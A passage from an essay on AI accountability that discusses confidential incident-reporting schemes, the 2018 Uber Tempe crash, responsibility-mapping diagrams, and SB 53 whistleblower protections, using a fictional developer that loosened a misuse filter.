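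A person who reports also gets limited protection from the Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power. As CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* sets out, the agency may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the agency has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
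- the person can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned about it.

Protection covers only inadvertent violations, so someone who knowingly takes a serious risk gets none. NASA passes reports about accidents and crimes to the relevant authorities with the names attached.

A similar scheme for AI would protect an engineer at the fictional developer who found she had tested the wrong version of the filter and reported it that week, but not an executive who had approved the filter despite knowing about the failed tests. The ten-day deadline could cause arguments. An engineer who saw a sign of the mistake in May but understood it in July would say her ten days began in July, while the regulator might say she should have understood it in May.

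Victims may object that a regulator knows someone broke a rule and doesn't punish them, while confidentiality keeps the public from learning who it was. One reply is that without the protection, many mistakes would stay secret, so the regulator couldn't punish them anyway and nobody could fix them. The aviation scheme also excludes accidents, and a company can still owe compensation even when its employee is protected from a penalty.

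This is a good reply for near misses, but it is less convincing if an engineer reports a mistake, managers do nothing and the same fault later hurts someone. In that case, the engineer should keep the protection, but the signer should have to explain publicly what the company did with the report. Some victims will still want someone punished, which a reporting scheme can't offer without discouraging the reports it depends on. The flood experiments suggest that many other people would agree with those victims.

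### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues reconstruct who was responsible for what, mainly from the official accident report.

The car's software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg and each time lost the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its ability to brake was limited, and it relied on a safety driver to take over, but the driver was distracted and reacted too late. Uber had not monitored whether the driver was paying attention, and had underestimated how much people relax when an automated system usually works. The National Transportation Safety Board also found that Uber had recently gone from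 two people in each car to one, and that the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

| Who | What they controlled | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Whether she watched the road and took over in time | Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation |
| Engineers | How the software tracked people, and when it braked or gave a warning | Prosecutors charged none of them |
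| Uber and its managers | The number of people in each car, checks on drivers, and the risk assessment | Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. It settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability |

Htin calls the driver a "liability sponge", which is much the same idea as a moral crumple zone. The label is partly right, because Uber's managers had months to add a second person or an alarm for inattention, while the driver had only seconds to react. But prosecutors had a reason to charge her. Uber had trained her to take over in an emergency, and she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road.

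A reviewer using the five questions would have paid more attention to those managers. The Information reported in December 2018 that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash to warn them about the programme's safety. The reviewer could have asked each recipient how they had answered and whether they could have stopped the tests. Ryan and colleagues also note evidence that Uber discouraged staff from speaking up and that some staff feared for the operation's survival.

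The accident report named no individual at Uber as responsible for the risk assessment. If an executive had signed off on having one driver per car, investigators would have known whom to question, even if the answer gave no grounds for criminal charges. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity because a civil trial could have examined Uber's decisions in public.

### Mapping responsibility before a release

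Ryan and colleagues propose diagrams that would let a company examine these responsibilities in advance. Arrows link people, organisations and AI systems to their tasks, and each arrow is labelled with a kind of responsibility. Someone can have a task as part of their role, help cause an event, have to justify what they did, or be legally liable. An AI system can only have a task or help cause an event, because nobody can ask it to justify itself the way they can ask a person.

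The safety team first diagrams the tasks as everyone is supposed to perform them. It then adds a word such as "late", "missing" or "insufficient" to a task and follows the arrows to see who would have to deal with the failure. In the Tempe diagram, an insufficient risk assessment leads to a weaker driving system, whose late warning leaves the driver with too little time. The diagram shows that other people's failures increased the driver's burden.

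The researchers also tried the method on an AI tool being developed to help doctors predict complications of diabetes. The training records had more missing values for patients from deprived areas. They marked the task of maintaining those records as only partly done, traced how this could make predictions worse for these patients, and added tasks to reduce the problem. The diagram would then become part of the evidence for the tool's safety case.

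For the looser filter, the same exercise might have produced these entries:

| Task | Who has it | Possible failure | What the developer should settle before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm requests | Misuse-testing team | Insufficient: the tests use only familiar wording | Who decides when the tests are out of date |
| Warn of an attack | Monitoring software | Late: the alert comes after the worm has spread | Who sets the alert threshold and has to justify it |
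| Restore the old filter | Engineer on duty | Missing: nobody is on duty at night | Which manager has to provide cover |
| Approve the change | The executive | Insufficient: she sees only a summary | Who gives her the original objections |

If a team drew this diagram before the release, it would notice that the executive's decision depended on an engineer being awake at three in the morning. After an attack, reviewers could compare the diagram with what happened, which would make it harder for managers to shift the blame onto the engineer.

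Ryan and colleagues haven't shown that the diagrams prevent accidents. They used the accident report to draw the Tempe diagram, so it was easy to choose the right failures. They also limit the method to systems built for a specific task and leave general-purpose models to later research, although they expect many of the same problems to arise there. Their Tempe diagram shows Uber as a single actor, without its individual managers. An AI developer would have to name people in its diagram and limit it to the tasks that matter most for a release.

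### Protecting people who object

Reviewers can learn how a signer treated an objection only if someone was willing to make one. California's SB 53 legally protects some employees who raise objections. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53.

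Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), developers must give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary of reports and responses. The quarterly summaries would make it harder for a board to say later that it never heard about a problem. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomes the secure channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights.

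The law leaves out many people who might notice a danger. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, and engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety don't qualify. An older California law protects employees in general, but only when they report a suspected breach of the law, so it doesn't cover an employee who reports a decision they consider dangerous but legal.

Even the security researcher who warned about the looser filter might not qualify for whistleblower protection under SB 53. The law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Here, a criminal asked for the worm and released it. The researcher would have a stronger claim if she reasonably believed that the change violated the developer's published safety framework.

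It can also be hard to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. Suppose the fictional developer fires the security researcher after the attack. The developer says it fired her for breaking its rules on sensitive information by sharing test results with an outside evaluator, not for her warning about the filter. She says that talking to the evaluator was her job and that the developer wanted to silence a critic.

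Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern. An independent reviewer could compare what she shared with what the rules allowed, and check how the developer had treated employees who shared similar material without criticising the company. SB 53 might not settle the matter, since private outside evaluators are not among the recipients it lists.

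A developer can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, on what its staff may tell the evaluator. After a dismissal like this, it could also let someone independent examine the investigation and publish the conclusion. Otherwise, the remaining staff must guess which conversations could get them dismissed, and some will avoid those conversations.
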